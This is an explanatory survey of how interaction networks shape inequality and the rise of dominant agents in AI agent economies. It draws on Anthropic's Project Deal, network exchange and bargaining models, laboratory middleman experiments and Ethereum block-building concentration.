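# Interaction networks and the emergence of dominant agents in AI agent economies

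## Agent economies, networks and what counts as dominance

An AI agent economy is a set of markets in which AI systems buy, sell, bargain or hire with little or no human involvement in individual deals. An agent here is an AI system that acts in a market for itself or for a principal (the person or company it works for). Most current agents are language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In older economic models, "agent" means any trader, human or not.

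In a large market, each agent deals with only some of the others. It sees only some offers and may be unable to contact or pay most other agents. The interaction network describes which agents can trade, compete or communicate with each other. Depending on its shape, the network may make it easier or harder for one agent to gain a disproportionate share of resources. To tell which, we must specify whether we mean a share of wealth, sales or attention, because the agent that leads in one may rank far down in another.

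### Agents that already buy, sell and hire

Shopping is currently the most common job for a trading agent. In October 2026, Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that about 200 agents were using Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe, including Meta's assistant Muse, which buys things for its users. The sums are still tiny. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compared this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same period in 2025, a ratio of about 1 to 2,000.

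Agents also hire each other. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents can do this and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Agents there build persistent reputations (Ramesh, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, 2026), and these presumably affect which agents get the next job.

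A much better-documented case is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which the company gave each of 69 employees $100 and an agent to trade with. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then haggled for a week on Slack, the messaging app, without checking back with anyone. They struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items.

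Besides the market with real goods, the company ran three copies purely for research. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. Instructions to haggle aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

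The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of staff in six offices, and the researchers re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

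### The worry about inequality

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin (designed or unplanned) and by permeability, meaning how much the sandbox and the human economy outside it can affect each other. They think the current course leads to an unplanned and highly permeable sandbox economy. In such an economy, inequality between agents carries over to the people they act for.

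Tomašev and colleagues base their argument about inequality on the fact that agents will differ in capability, computing power, data and budget. They cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, as also happened in Project Deal. They add that agents can negotiate far more often than people, so an advantage that a human bargainer would have a few times a month might recur thousands of times a day. They call this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading in shares.

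One remedy they discuss, which comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is to give every user's agent the same amount of a special currency and let the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. They concede that a more capable agent may bid better.

All of this explains inequality, but not dominance. Everyone with access to the better model has the same advantage, so the result would be a large group of winners, like the Opus users in Anthropic's mixed markets. For a single agent to become dominant, its gains have to increase its ability to gain more.

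In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat agents as consumers, producers and bargainers, and ask what would stop a firm made of them from growing without limit. Human firms run into trouble as they grow because managers can't pass on everything they know and staff need monitoring. AI agents share information almost instantly, and developers could in theory design them not to shirk. Production by agents also generates training data that improves the agents and so lowers the cost of further production. A firm can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. If costs keep falling as firms expand, markets will tend to become concentrated. Hadfield and Koh also point to a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which cheaper coordination causes an economy to shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very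 large ones operating across many industries.

This argument for dominance is stronger than the one about negotiating skill, but Hadfield and Koh offer it as a possibility for economists to study, and it rests more on models than on data from working agent markets. Specialisation pushes against dominance, and Tomašev and colleagues expect it among agents paid for specific contributions to a larger task, with each agent finding a niche and ignoring the rest of the economy. Neither account explains what happens when each agent can reach only some of the others.

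### Nodes, links and hubs

In an example with six agents, A to F, agent A can deal with B, C, D and E. B and C can also deal with each other. F can deal only with E.

Each agent is a node in the network, and a link joins each pair of agents that can deal with each other. An agent's degree is its number of links: four for A, two each for B, C and E, and one each for D and F. A hub is an agent with far more links than most others, and A is the closest to one here. In a complete network every agent can deal with every other, which for six agents takes 15 links (6 × 5 ÷ 2), but this network has only six. In a sparse network each agent can deal with only a few others. The difference in the number of links grows quickly as agents are added. A complete network of 10,000 agents has almost 50 million links, while a sparse one with ten links per agent has 50,000.

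The density of a trading network depends on whether its links represent permitted deals or actual ones. In Project Deal, any agent could make an offer for any other's goods, so the network of permitted deals was complete, linking all 2,346 possible pairs. The network of actual deals was sparse, since the 186 deals in the real market linked at most 186 of those pairs, under 8 per cent.

### Measuring concentration

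Suppose the six agents hold 60, 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 units of wealth, 100 in all. A concentration index summarises in a single number how unequal the shares are. The simplest is the top share, here 60 per cent. The top three agents together hold 80 per cent.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so large holders count for much more than small ones. If one agent holds 60% of the total, three hold 10% each and two hold 5% each, the HHI is 3,600 + (3 × 100) + (2 × 25) = 3,950. It would be 1,667 for six equal agents and 10,000 if one agent owned everything.

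The Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps in holdings between every pair of agents, divided by the number of agents times total wealth. Here there are 15 pairs. The agent with 60 is 50 ahead of three others and 55 ahead of two, which makes 260. The three agents with 10 are each 5 ahead of the two with 5, which adds 30. The coefficient is therefore 290 / (6 × 100), or about 0.48. Perfect equality gives 0. The maximum is 0.83 for six agents and approaches 1 as the number of agents rises.

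These numbers can disagree, as a few invented cases show.

| Holdings | Top share | Top three | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal agents | 17% | 50% | 1,667 | 0 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 60% | 80% | 3,950 | 0.48 |
| 33, 33, 31, 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 97% | 3,142 | 0.48 |
| The 60 split into six accounts of 10 | 10% | 30% | 950 | 0.08 |

The second and third rows have the same Gini coefficient to two decimals, even though one describes an economy with a single agent far larger than the rest and the other describes an economy where three agents of nearly equal size hold almost everything. The economy with no single leader is more concentrated when measured by the share of the top three.

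The last row describes a problem particular to software. One owner can run many agents, and measuring wealth by account instead of by owner then hides nearly all of the concentration. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a hostile version, the Sybil attack, in which one actor creates many fake identities to claim an unfair share of a resource. Hadfield and Koh note that the identity and registration systems that would tie agents to owners don't yet exist. Until they do, any index computed per agent is probably best read as a lower limit on the concentration among owners.

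### Dominance, inequality and position

A dominant agent is a single agent whose share of the resources is large, lasts, and does not shrink towards zero as the economy grows. There is no sharp threshold for "large", though 60 per cent would clearly count. Requiring the share to last rules out an agent that is briefly ahead after one lucky trade, so a single snapshot of holdings cannot establish dominance.

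The condition about growth does the most to distinguish dominance from inequality. If half the agents in an economy each hold three times as much as each agent in the other half, the Gini coefficient is 0.25 whether there are six agents or six million. Each richer agent holds a quarter of the total in the six-agent economy but a negligible share in the larger one, where no agent is dominant even though inequality is the same.

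The HHI is more useful here. With shares written as fractions, it always lies between the square of the top share and the top share itself (0.36, 0.395 and 0.60 in the six-agent example). So as agents join, the HHI approaches zero if and only if the top share does, which is not guaranteed for the Gini coefficient.

Being well connected is different from being wealthy. Network scientists call an agent's importance in the pattern of links its centrality, and degree is the crudest measure of it. In the earlier example of agents A to F, if D owned a large data centre and rented all of it to A, D could hold 60 per cent of the wealth with a single link. Agent A, with four links, might be a directory that everyone consults and hardly anyone pays. Agent E has only two links, but it is on the only route between F and the other agents, which may be worth more than A's four links. Degree doesn't reflect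 this advantage, but a measure of how often an agent lies on the routes between others would.

### Links that make wealth, and wealth that makes links

The network can affect who ends up with what in at least four ways. First, it limits alternatives. F can buy only from E, so E has little reason to offer F a good price. Second, it makes some agents intermediaries. E is a critical trader between F and the rest, so it can take a cut of deals between them. Third, it influences where new links form. A newcomer that finds partners through existing contacts is more likely to link to an agent that already has many links, a tendency known as preferential attachment. Fourth, it determines whose wealth can flow to whom, which affects whether repeated trading concentrates a fixed fraction of all wealth in one agent, a state physicists call condensation.

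Wealth can also lead to more links. A rich agent can pay for more computing power, search more listings and keep more negotiations going at once. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents with a record of useful work to command higher prices and, because of their reputation, to be more sought after as partners. Hadfield and Koh worry that this process could go so far that everyone herds towards a few agents with long and favourable records, even when that is inefficient. They suggest that erasing some records might prevent this, but would make bad behaviour harder to punish.

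If the richest agents in a market also have the most links, the links may have made them rich, or they may have used their money to buy the links. Or the agents may just be good at their work, which would bring them both wealth and links.

Project Deal is a rare example of that last possibility, because Anthropic assigned the models in its mixed markets at random and let every agent approach every other. Opus users still closed about two more deals each, although deals are an imperfect count of links because two agents can trade more than once. Permitted contacts and budgets can't explain the difference, since they were the same for everyone. The more capable model produced both the better prices and the extra deals. Someone who saw only the record of trades might have concluded that some agents did well because they traded more.

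A researcher can isolate the network's effect only by fixing the links before trading starts and then changing nothing else. This is easy in a mathematical model but rarely possible in a live market.

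## Prices when each buyer can reach only some sellers

*Economic Properties of Social Networks* (Kakade, Kearns and colleagues, 2004) describes a market where buyers are identical except for their links, and so are sellers. Every buyer starts with one unit of money and wants only the good. Every seller starts with one unit of the good, which it can sell in fractions, and wants only money. Buyers can buy only from sellers they are linked to.

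At the equilibrium prices, every seller sells out and every buyer spends all its money at the cheapest seller it can reach. No trader sets these prices. If every seller has at least one buyer, exactly one set of such prices exists. Each seller has one unit to sell, so its price is also its income.

### Two sellers and three buyers

Suppose seller A is linked to buyers 1, 2 and 3, while seller B is linked only to buyer 3. Buyers 1 and 2 have to spend their money at A, so A earns at least 2. Any money buyer 3 spent at A would push A's price above 2 and leave B's below 1, so buyer 3 spends everything at B. A earns 2 and B earns 1. Buyers 1 and 2 get half a unit of the good each, and buyer 3 gets a whole unit.

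If we add a link between buyer 2 and B, buyer 2 would switch to B at the old prices because B is cheaper. But if buyer 2 spent all its money there, B would earn 2 and A only 1, and buyers 2 and 3 would both prefer A. The market settles only when the two prices are equal. There are 3 units of money and 2 units of the good, so each seller earns 1.5. A gets 1 from buyer 1 and 0.5 from the other two buyers combined.

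A still has three links, but its income has fallen by a quarter because one of its buyers now has an alternative. Buyer 1 now gets two thirds of a unit instead of half, although its own links haven't changed. Buyer 3 loses a third of a unit because it now has competition at B.

Adding a third seller makes it even clearer that degree isn't the source of the advantage. If seller C joins the original network with links to all three buyers, buyer 1 can buy from A, buyer 2 from C and buyer 3 from B, all at a price of 1. A and C have three links each and B has only one, but all three sellers earn the same. Degree only limits how much a seller can earn. A seller with three links can't earn more than 3, because its buyers have only 3 units of money between them.

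### Captive groups

Buyers can be short of sellers as a group even if each can reach several. Suppose ten buyers can reach only three sellers between them. All 10 units of their money must go to those three sellers, who therefore earn at least 3.33 each on average. The buyers share at most three units of the good, so they get at most 0.3 each on average. Kearns's lecture slides, *Trading in Networks* (2014), call such buyers "captives" of their sellers. The slides apply these limits to every member of the two groups, but in general they hold only on average. For example, three buyers share two sellers in the original two-seller network, so the sellers earn 1.5 on average, but B earns only 1.

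The limits are exact for the group with the highest ratio of buyers to sellers, so every price can be calculated. The procedure in *A Network Formation Game for Bipartite Exchange Economies*, by Even-Dar, Kearns and Suri, finds the group of buyers with the highest ratio, sets its sellers' price equal to that ratio, removes those buyers and sellers from the network, and repeats. In the original network, buyers 1 and 2 can buy only from A, so A's price is 2. That leaves buyer 3 and B, so B's price is 1. After the new link, the group with the highest ratio is all three buyers with both sellers, so both prices are 1.5.

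Kakade and colleagues prove that, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, all prices are equal if and only if every group of traders on one side can reach at least as many traders on the other. This is equivalent to being able to pair each buyer with a different seller along existing links. A very sparse network can meet this condition. For 1,000 buyers and 1,000 sellers, 1,000 well-placed links out of a possible million are enough.

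### Random networks and networks with hubs

In a random network, each buyer-seller pair has the same chance of being linked. Kakade and colleagues show that, whatever that chance is, the probability that all prices are equal approaches 1 as the market grows.

A fixed chance of a link gives traders in bigger markets more links, so this result doesn't show whether a few links each would be enough. Donna, Schenone and Veramendi (2017), in *Networks, Frictions, and Price Dispersion*, simulated markets with 10,000 sellers in a related model where each seller has one indivisible item and each buyer wants one. With an average of ten links per buyer, over 99% of sellers got the same price. With one link per buyer, only 5% did. Ten links reach only 0.1% of the sellers, so buyers can know of very few sellers and almost all still pay the same price. Competition spreads through intermediate traders,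 because a buyer who could go elsewhere affects the price for buyers who couldn't.

Preferential attachment, which favours traders who already have many links, produces widely differing prices. In the simplest version, one buyer and one seller join at each step with one link each. Kakade and colleagues prove that the ratio between the highest and lowest price then grows at least in proportion to the number of sellers, n. Giving each new buyer more links slows this growth. With k links, the ratio grows at least as fast as n to the power 2/(1 + k), which for three links is the square root of n. In simulations with up to 250 buyers and 250 sellers, the estimated powers were 1.02, 0.71, 0.57 and 0.53 for one to four links, close to the theoretical 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4. Making some of the new links at random also greatly narrowed the price gap.

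The gap between the richest and poorest sellers can grow without limit even if no seller dominates the market. A hub in this kind of market can earn thousands of times as much as the worst-placed seller while its share of the total money shrinks towards zero. In the simplest version, the fraction of sellers earning more than some amount w falls at least as fast as 1/w², so the richest of n sellers should earn at most roughly √n out of n units of money. That is about 1% of the money with 10,000 sellers and 0.1% with a million. The gap is so wide partly because the poorest sellers also get poorer.

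Degree predicts income poorly even here. Kakade and colleagues could calculate a seller's price to within a few hundredths using only the traders up to three steps away, but estimates based only on the seller's number of links were much worse.

On eBay, auction prices for the same item from the same seller typically vary by 10–15% around their average, and the site gives some listings far more prominence than others. Donna and colleagues fitted their model to eBay and calculated that the variation in prices would fall by 35–45% if every buyer and seller had the same chance of a link. This suggests that uneven exposure accounts for a good part of the variation.

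### Trade data and human traders

Kakade and colleagues also applied their model to United Nations data on trade between countries in 2002. They took the 70 largest trading nations and linked each to its top three partners. They randomly made each country a buyer or a seller, calculated the prices, and averaged them over 1,000 such draws. An equal network would have given every country a price of $1. The United States got $4.42, Germany $4.01, Italy $3.67 and France $3.16, while many countries got well under $1.

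When they instead linked each country to its top ten partners, prices ranged only from just below $1 to $1.10. In another version, they went back to three partners and merged the 15 members of the European Union into one trader. The EU's price was $7.18 and the United States' was $4.50, although the United States had more links.

This is a weak test of the theory. The prices come from the model, and nobody compared them with what countries actually earned from trade. Every country had the same single unit to sell, and the result depended heavily on whether the researchers counted three partners or ten. The exercise does show how much inequality a realistic pattern of links could produce by itself.

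Experiments with people are better evidence. Kearns reports sessions in which 36 people traded "milk" for "wheat" along the links of various networks and were paid in proportion to what they obtained. The model's equilibrium predicted individual earnings better than degree or other measures of centrality did. A mixture of 75% equilibrium and 25% equal shares predicted them best, so people seem to have partly offset the effect of the network. In *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining*, D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl found only partial support for the expected effects of degree among traders in 24 Ugandan villages.

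### Traders who bargain or set prices

Real sellers take part in setting their prices. *Bargaining in Stationary Networks* (Manea, 2011) models this as bargaining between linked pairs of traders who meet at random. At each meeting, one of the two proposes how to split the gains from a deal. If they agree, they leave and identical newcomers take their places. If not, they wait for another meeting, and the delay makes a deal worth slightly less to them.

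One of Manea's examples is the two-seller network above. As the loss from waiting approaches zero, A gets two thirds of the gains from each deal and B gets half. A and buyer 3 stop trading with each other, because A can get two thirds elsewhere and buyer 3 can get half, which adds up to more than the total gains from a deal between them. With the extra link between buyer 2 and B, both sellers get three fifths.

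The captive groups are the same as in the exchange economy, but they matter less. Where m buyers face k sellers, each seller's price is m/k in the exchange economy, while in Manea's model each seller gets m/(m + k) of each deal. Having many links is no more useful than in the exchange economy. In another example, four sellers have two captive buyers each, and a ninth buyer is linked to all four. Manea's formula gives every buyer 4/13 of the gains, about 31%, including the one with four links.

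So far the lesson holds, but it depends on traders meeting at random. In *Price Dispersion in Stationary Networked Markets* (Talamàs, 2019), traders choose whom to make offers to. If all buyers value the good equally and all sellers have the same costs, A's advantage vanishes, and every deal splits the gains equally as the loss from waiting approaches zero. Only a trader's best alternative matters in this model, so a second captive doesn't help A. The network affects prices only when values or costs differ.

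Scarcity probably explains the disagreement. In the exchange economy, buyers 1 and 2 compete for A's single unit. In Talamàs's market, a new seller replaces each one who leaves, so a buyer who holds out for a better price risks only a delay.

A software agent that sells translations can usually serve another customer at almost no cost. *Bertrand Networks* (2013) models a similar market, in which each seller can serve any number of buyers but must charge them all the same price, and buyers choose the cheapest seller they can reach. Suppose seller A can reach three buyers, seller B can reach only buyer 3, each buyer will pay up to 1, and production is free. A can always charge 1 and earn 2 from the two buyers who can't reach B. It will never charge less than 2/3, because even selling to all three buyers would then bring in less than 2. B can therefore charge just under 2/3 and be sure of getting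 buyer 3. In equilibrium both sellers vary their prices unpredictably, and on average A earns 2 and B earns 2/3.

Once buyer 2 is linked to B, A has only one captive buyer and its average income falls to 1. If buyer 1 is also linked to B, neither seller has captive buyers, and they undercut each other until both earn nothing, which leaves B worse off than it was before that link.

| Links | Income, Kakade and colleagues | Share of each deal, Manea | Share of each deal, Talamàs | Average income, *Bertrand Networks* |
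|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to 1, 2, 3; B to 3 | A 2, B 1 | A 2/3, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 2, B 2/3 |
| Add B to 2 | A 1.5, B 1.5 | A 3/5, B 3/5 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1, B 2/3 |
| Add B to 1 as well | A 1.5, B 1.5 | A 3/5, B 3/5 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 0, B 0 |

According to *Settling the Time and Structural Complexity of Bertrand Networks* (2026), sellers in any connected part of a Bertrand network earn nothing in equilibrium unless at least one of them has captive buyers. Captive buyers therefore matter even more for sellers with unlimited capacity than they do in the exchange economy.

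Language-model agents may not bargain like any of these traders. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between such agents, each with one buyer and one seller and no network. When models negotiated against themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. In Manea's version of the two-seller network, the worst-placed buyers get 33% and the best-placed gets 50%. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but the choice of model could easily matter more than a buyer's position.

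### When traders can buy new links

A captive buyer has a reason to look for another seller. Even-Dar and colleagues return to the exchange economy, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and let any trader add links at a fixed cost each. They then look for networks in which no trader could do better by changing the links it pays for. In every such network, each trader's income, before paying for links, is at least 1 minus the cost of a link, or 0.9 if a link costs 0.1. This is because a trader earning less than 1 can always raise its income to 1 by buying one well-chosen link.

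Large differences in income can persist only when links are expensive. A seller can keep five captive buyers, each getting a fifth of a unit, only if a link costs at least 0.8. The buyers won't pay that much for a fifth of a unit, so the seller has to pay for all five links. It takes in 5, spends at least 4 on links, and has at most 1 left, which is no more than it would have earned from a single buyer who paid for the link.

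## Middlemen and the routes they control

In the previous section's markets, buyers and sellers traded only if they shared a link. Agents without such a link have to trade through middlemen, who can charge a fee. *Trading in Networks: Theory and Experiments* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2017) models a single trade in which all the middlemen post their prices at once. The good then takes the cheapest route from seller to buyer. Each middleman on that route earns the price it posted, and the others earn nothing. If even the cheapest route costs more than the trade is worth, the trade fails and no one earns anything.

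A critical trader is a middleman who lies on every route between a given buyer and seller, as E did between F and agents A to D in the earlier six-agent example.

### One route or two

If a trade is worth 100 tokens and the only route runs through one middleman, that middleman can charge the full 100. If the route runs through two middlemen in a row, both are critical, and any two prices that add up to 100 are an equilibrium, meaning that neither middleman can gain by changing only its own price. They might charge 50 each, or 90 and 10. Both charging 100 is also an equilibrium, but the trade then fails. Neither can make it happen at a profit by lowering only its own price, because the other already charges the full value of the trade.

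Now suppose there are two rival routes with one middleman on each. Whoever charges less gets the trade, so they undercut each other until both charge nothing.

With two middlemen on each route, zero prices are still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the pair on the first route charge 50 each and the pair on the second charge 100 each. The first pair then takes the whole value of the trade, although neither member is critical. If one member of the second pair cut its price to zero, the second route would still cost 100, the same as the first. The second pair could win the trade at a profit only if both members cut their prices together.

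Choi, Galeotti and Goyal prove that in any equilibrium, in any network, the middlemen take all the value of the trade, take none of it, or charge so much that the trade fails. Any split in between is unstable. If one route cost 60 and every other route cost more, a middleman on it could charge slightly more and keep the trade. If two separate routes tied for cheapest at 60, a middleman on one of them could win the trade outright by charging slightly less.

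A critical trader, one that every route passes through, rules out the outcome where middlemen get nothing. But the critical trader doesn't necessarily get the money. If the good has to pass through a critical trader and then along one of two rival routes with two middlemen each, one equilibrium is for the critical trader to charge 100 and the rest nothing. In another, the critical trader charges nothing, the middlemen on one route charge 50 each, and those on the other charge 100 each.

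Standard measures of centrality can also rank equally critical middlemen differently. In a chain of four middlemen, they rank the middle two above the outer two, even though losing any one of the four would stop the trade.

Trade becomes less reliable when middlemen don't know what it is worth. If the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a single critical trader does best by charging 50, and trade happens half the time. Two in a row each charge about 33, which raises the total to about 67, and trade happens only a third of the time. Choi, Galeotti and Goyal find more generally that as the number of middlemen rises, each charges less and trade becomes less likely.

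Letting middlemen post prices also gives them an advantage. In Nguyen, Subramanian and Berry's *Searching and Bargaining with Middlemen* (2018), traders instead meet at random and bargain over each deal. As the loss from waiting approaches zero, so does the middleman's fee per deal, because producers and consumers can hold out for better terms while middlemen make money only by reselling quickly. However, the model has many middlemen in every position, so no single middleman is critical.

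### Prices in the laboratory

To find out which equilibrium people would settle on, Choi, Galeotti and Goyal ran experiments with 156 students at University College London in 2012. They used rings of 4, 6 and 10 traders, and a ring of six hubs, each with two more traders (spokes) attached. Each session used one network for 60 rounds. In every round, the software reshuffled positions and picked a buyer and a seller who weren't neighbours. The middlemen each posted a price between 0 and 100 tokens for a trade worth 100 tokens, with 60 tokens worth £1.

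A ring always has two separate routes between buyer and seller, so no middleman is critical. Trade never failed in the rings. The middlemen took about 5 tokens in total in the ring of 4 and between 10 and 20 in the larger rings. In the network with hubs, a single middleman on the only route was critical and took 99 tokens. When there were two middlemen on the only route, they split 96 tokens about equally.

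The most informative cases had both a critical trader and rival routes. In these cases, the middlemen took 62 to 83 tokens in total. In the last 20 rounds, 67–80% of this went to the critical traders, although the route always included at least as many non-critical ones. In one case, the route split after a critical trader into a short branch with one more middleman and a long branch with three. The critical trader charged about 50, the middleman on the short branch about 24, and the three on the long branch about 8 each, so the two branches cost about the same.

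Choi, Galeotti and Goyal conclude that middlemen take a large share of the value if and only if there is a critical trader. The theory alone doesn't imply this, since it also allows non-critical middlemen to take everything. The conclusion is about which equilibrium people choose, and the evidence for it comes from networks with at most two routes between buyer and seller.

### High prices without a critical trader

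Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested the claim on larger networks with the same game in *Trading in Complex Networks* (2019), published in a journal the following year as *Effect of network topology and node centrality on trading*. The main networks had 26 nodes with an average of three links each. In each session, 24 people played the middlemen, and the other two nodes were the buyer and seller. Two sessions used a random network, and two used a small-world network, where most links join near neighbours and a few are long-distance shortcuts. People kept the same positions for 15 rounds before the software reshuffled them.

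None of these networks had a critical trader, so the earlier experiments suggested that prices would be close to zero. Instead, the cheapest route cost an average of 28 tokens out of 100 in the random network and 77 in the small-world network, where almost a third of trades failed. Despite these failures, middlemen in the small-world network earned about twice as much per round as those in the random one (2.38 tokens each, compared with 1.10).

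| Network | Critical traders | Average cost of the route, out of 100 | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 4 (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal) | None | 5 | 100% |
| Rings of 6 and 10 (same) | None | 10–20 | 100% |
| Hubs and spokes, two routes (same) | None | 28 | 95% across all hub cases |
| Hubs and spokes, two routes (same) | One or two | 62–83 | as above |
| Hubs and spokes, one route (same) | One or two | 96–99 | as above |
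| Random, 50 nodes (Cardoso and colleagues) | None | 6 | 100% |
| Random, 26 nodes (same) | None | 28 | 97% |
| Small-world, 26 nodes (same) | None | 77 | 68% |

In the smaller random network, many small charges added up to a large one. Cardoso and colleagues deliberately placed buyers and sellers far apart, so the cheapest route usually went through about five middlemen. Each charged only about 5.5 tokens, close to what the lone middleman on the winning route charged in the ring of 4.

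That can't explain the result in the small-world network, where the cheapest route had only about six middlemen, each charging about 13 tokens. People there were worse at competing prices down and at keeping the total below 100 than the earlier experiments would suggest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because rival routes with several middlemen each can get stuck at high prices, but it does undermine the rule that middlemen need a critical position to take a large share.

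Middlemen that sat on a larger share of the shortest routes earned more, because those routes were more often the cheapest and so brought them more sales. Their position made no significant difference to the prices they posted, and the share of all possible routes that ran through them didn't predict their earnings.

People seem to have used a simple rule. After a round on the cheapest route, they raised their price by 2.60 tokens on average, and after a round off it, they cut their price by 1.20. The effect of this rule depends on the number of separate routes. Suppose several routes of equal length take turns being the cheapest. With two routes, a middleman's price goes up by 2.60 in one round and down by 1.20 in the next, so it keeps rising. With three, it rises by only 0.20 every three rounds. With four, it falls by 1.00 every four rounds until it reaches zero. Cardoso and colleagues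 found the same threshold in simulations of 10,000 rounds, where costs fell to zero once there were more than three routes with no middleman in common.

If this rule held everywhere, a single competitor would do little to restrain a middleman. But in the earlier experiments, the rings had only two routes and costs still fell over time. The difference may be due to the shorter routes, or to those students changing places every round.

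Cardoso and colleagues write that middlemen made large profits in all the networks they studied, but their supplement contradicts this. In a session with 48 people on a random network of 50 nodes, averaging four links per node, the cheapest route cost only 6 tokens and middlemen earned almost nothing. One extra link per trader may have provided enough alternative routes to restore competition, though a single session is weak evidence.

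### Linking around the broker

A middleman that charges a lot gives others a reason to link around it. In *Structural holes in social networks*, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2007) let agents choose their own links. Any two agents who can reach each other create one unit of value, which they share equally with any critical traders between them. Other middlemen get nothing. Both agents must agree to a link, and each pays a fixed cost for it.

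If agents can have any number of links, they form a star, where one broker links to everyone and nobody else has any other link. Goyal and Vega-Redondo's 2005 draft gives the exact conditions. In a large group, the star is the only stable network if a link costs each side between 1/6 and 1/2 of the value of a trade. If a link costs more than 1/2, an economy with no links is also stable, because the first link would cost more than it returns. The star becomes impossible only when a link costs far more, about 17 times the value of a trade for 100 agents.

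With 100 agents and a link cost of 0.4, the broker earns about 1,627 units and each other agent earns about 33. Before link costs, the broker's share of the total value is (n + 1)/3n for n agents, which is 34% here and never falls below a third. The broker is therefore a dominant agent in the full sense. The hubs in Kakade and colleagues' market were also very rich compared with the poorest sellers, but their share of the total shrank as the market grew.

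The other agents accept this because linking directly to each other costs each of them more than it gains. Two agents who link directly each get half the value of their trade instead of a third, a gain of only 1/6, and they still need the broker for all their other trades. They would bypass the broker if a link cost each of them less than that gain.

As a group, the agents would do much better in a ring. A ring of 100 agents needs only one more link than a star and has no critical traders, so everyone would earn 48.7, which is more than 99 of the 100 earn in a star. But two agents on opposite sides of the ring can link to each other and each drop an old link. The ring then becomes a line with the two of them in important positions, where they collect a share of many trades.

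This scheme requires trust, because each of the two agents would do better if it kept its old link while the other dropped one. If agents consider only plans that neither partner would want to break, a large enough ring is stable too. According to the draft, the ring would still be fragile, because accidentally losing one link could start a series of changes that ends in a star.

If the number of links per agent is limited, the outcome changes. No one can link to everyone, so routes become long and expensive. In the published version, agents at opposite ends then link to each other to avoid paying so many middlemen, forming a ring with equal payoffs. In the 2005 draft, Goyal and Vega-Redondo had expected several local hubs instead, which suggests that the outcome is sensitive to the details.

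A software broker could probably handle a very large number of links, so only the cost of a link might prevent a star network from forming around it. Connecting to another agent may cost almost nothing, but checking that it is trustworthy could be expensive enough to keep agents from bypassing the broker.

In *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2023) had groups of 10, 50 and 100 people build networks and compared two ways of paying middlemen. When middlemen got a share only if every route between two traders ran through them, people built interconnected rings and inequality stayed modest. When the middlemen on the shortest route got a share even if other routes existed, a few hubs held most of the links and inequality rose steeply with group size.

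In simulations of 100-agent groups in the study's 2022 draft, the best-paid agent earned about 7 times the median when only critical traders got a share, and about 26 times the median when traders on the shortest route did. The average distance between agents was 23 steps in the first case and fewer than 3 in the second.

The payment rule that leads to a star in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model led to rings when people built the networks. One likely reason is that their model lets two agents add a link and drop others in a single coordinated move. In the experiment, people proposed and removed links one at a time, which makes a ring harder to break. The other payment rule may fit software traders better, because they often have good reason to prefer the shortest route, and that would make hubs more likely.

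The possibility of a rival may not restrain a middleman either. Gilles and Diamantaras (2013), in *Platform Competition as Network Contestability*, consider a middleman that is unsure whether a competitor will appear. If it thinks a competitor is unlikely, and expects few customers to stay loyal if one does appear, it charges the maximum price, because low prices now would gain it little later.

### Builders on Ethereum

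The market for assembling blocks on Ethereum is a real economy of software middlemen. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that grows one block at a time. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how traders called searchers look for profitable opportunities in pending transactions, such as a price difference between two exchanges. They send bundles of transactions through private channels to some or all of the middlemen called builders. Each builder combines these bundles with public transactions into a complete block and bids to have it added to the chain. Relays pass the highest bid to the proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add a block. The proposer signs the winning block and collects the bid. This process produced over 92.5% of blocks as of December 2025.

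For any single block, the proposer is a critical trader and the builders are rivals. If all builders had the same orders, they would bid nearly all their revenue to the proposer. But the proposer's position doesn't last, because another participant proposes the next block. A builder can gain a more durable advantage if searchers send it orders that its rivals never see.

In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, together built 87.7% of blocks. The HHI was therefore at least 3,850, which makes the market about as concentrated as the earlier example in which one of six agents held 60%. By December 2025, BuilderNet, which several operators run jointly, had taken over Beaverbuild's share. Zhang and colleagues report that the market was still highly concentrated then.

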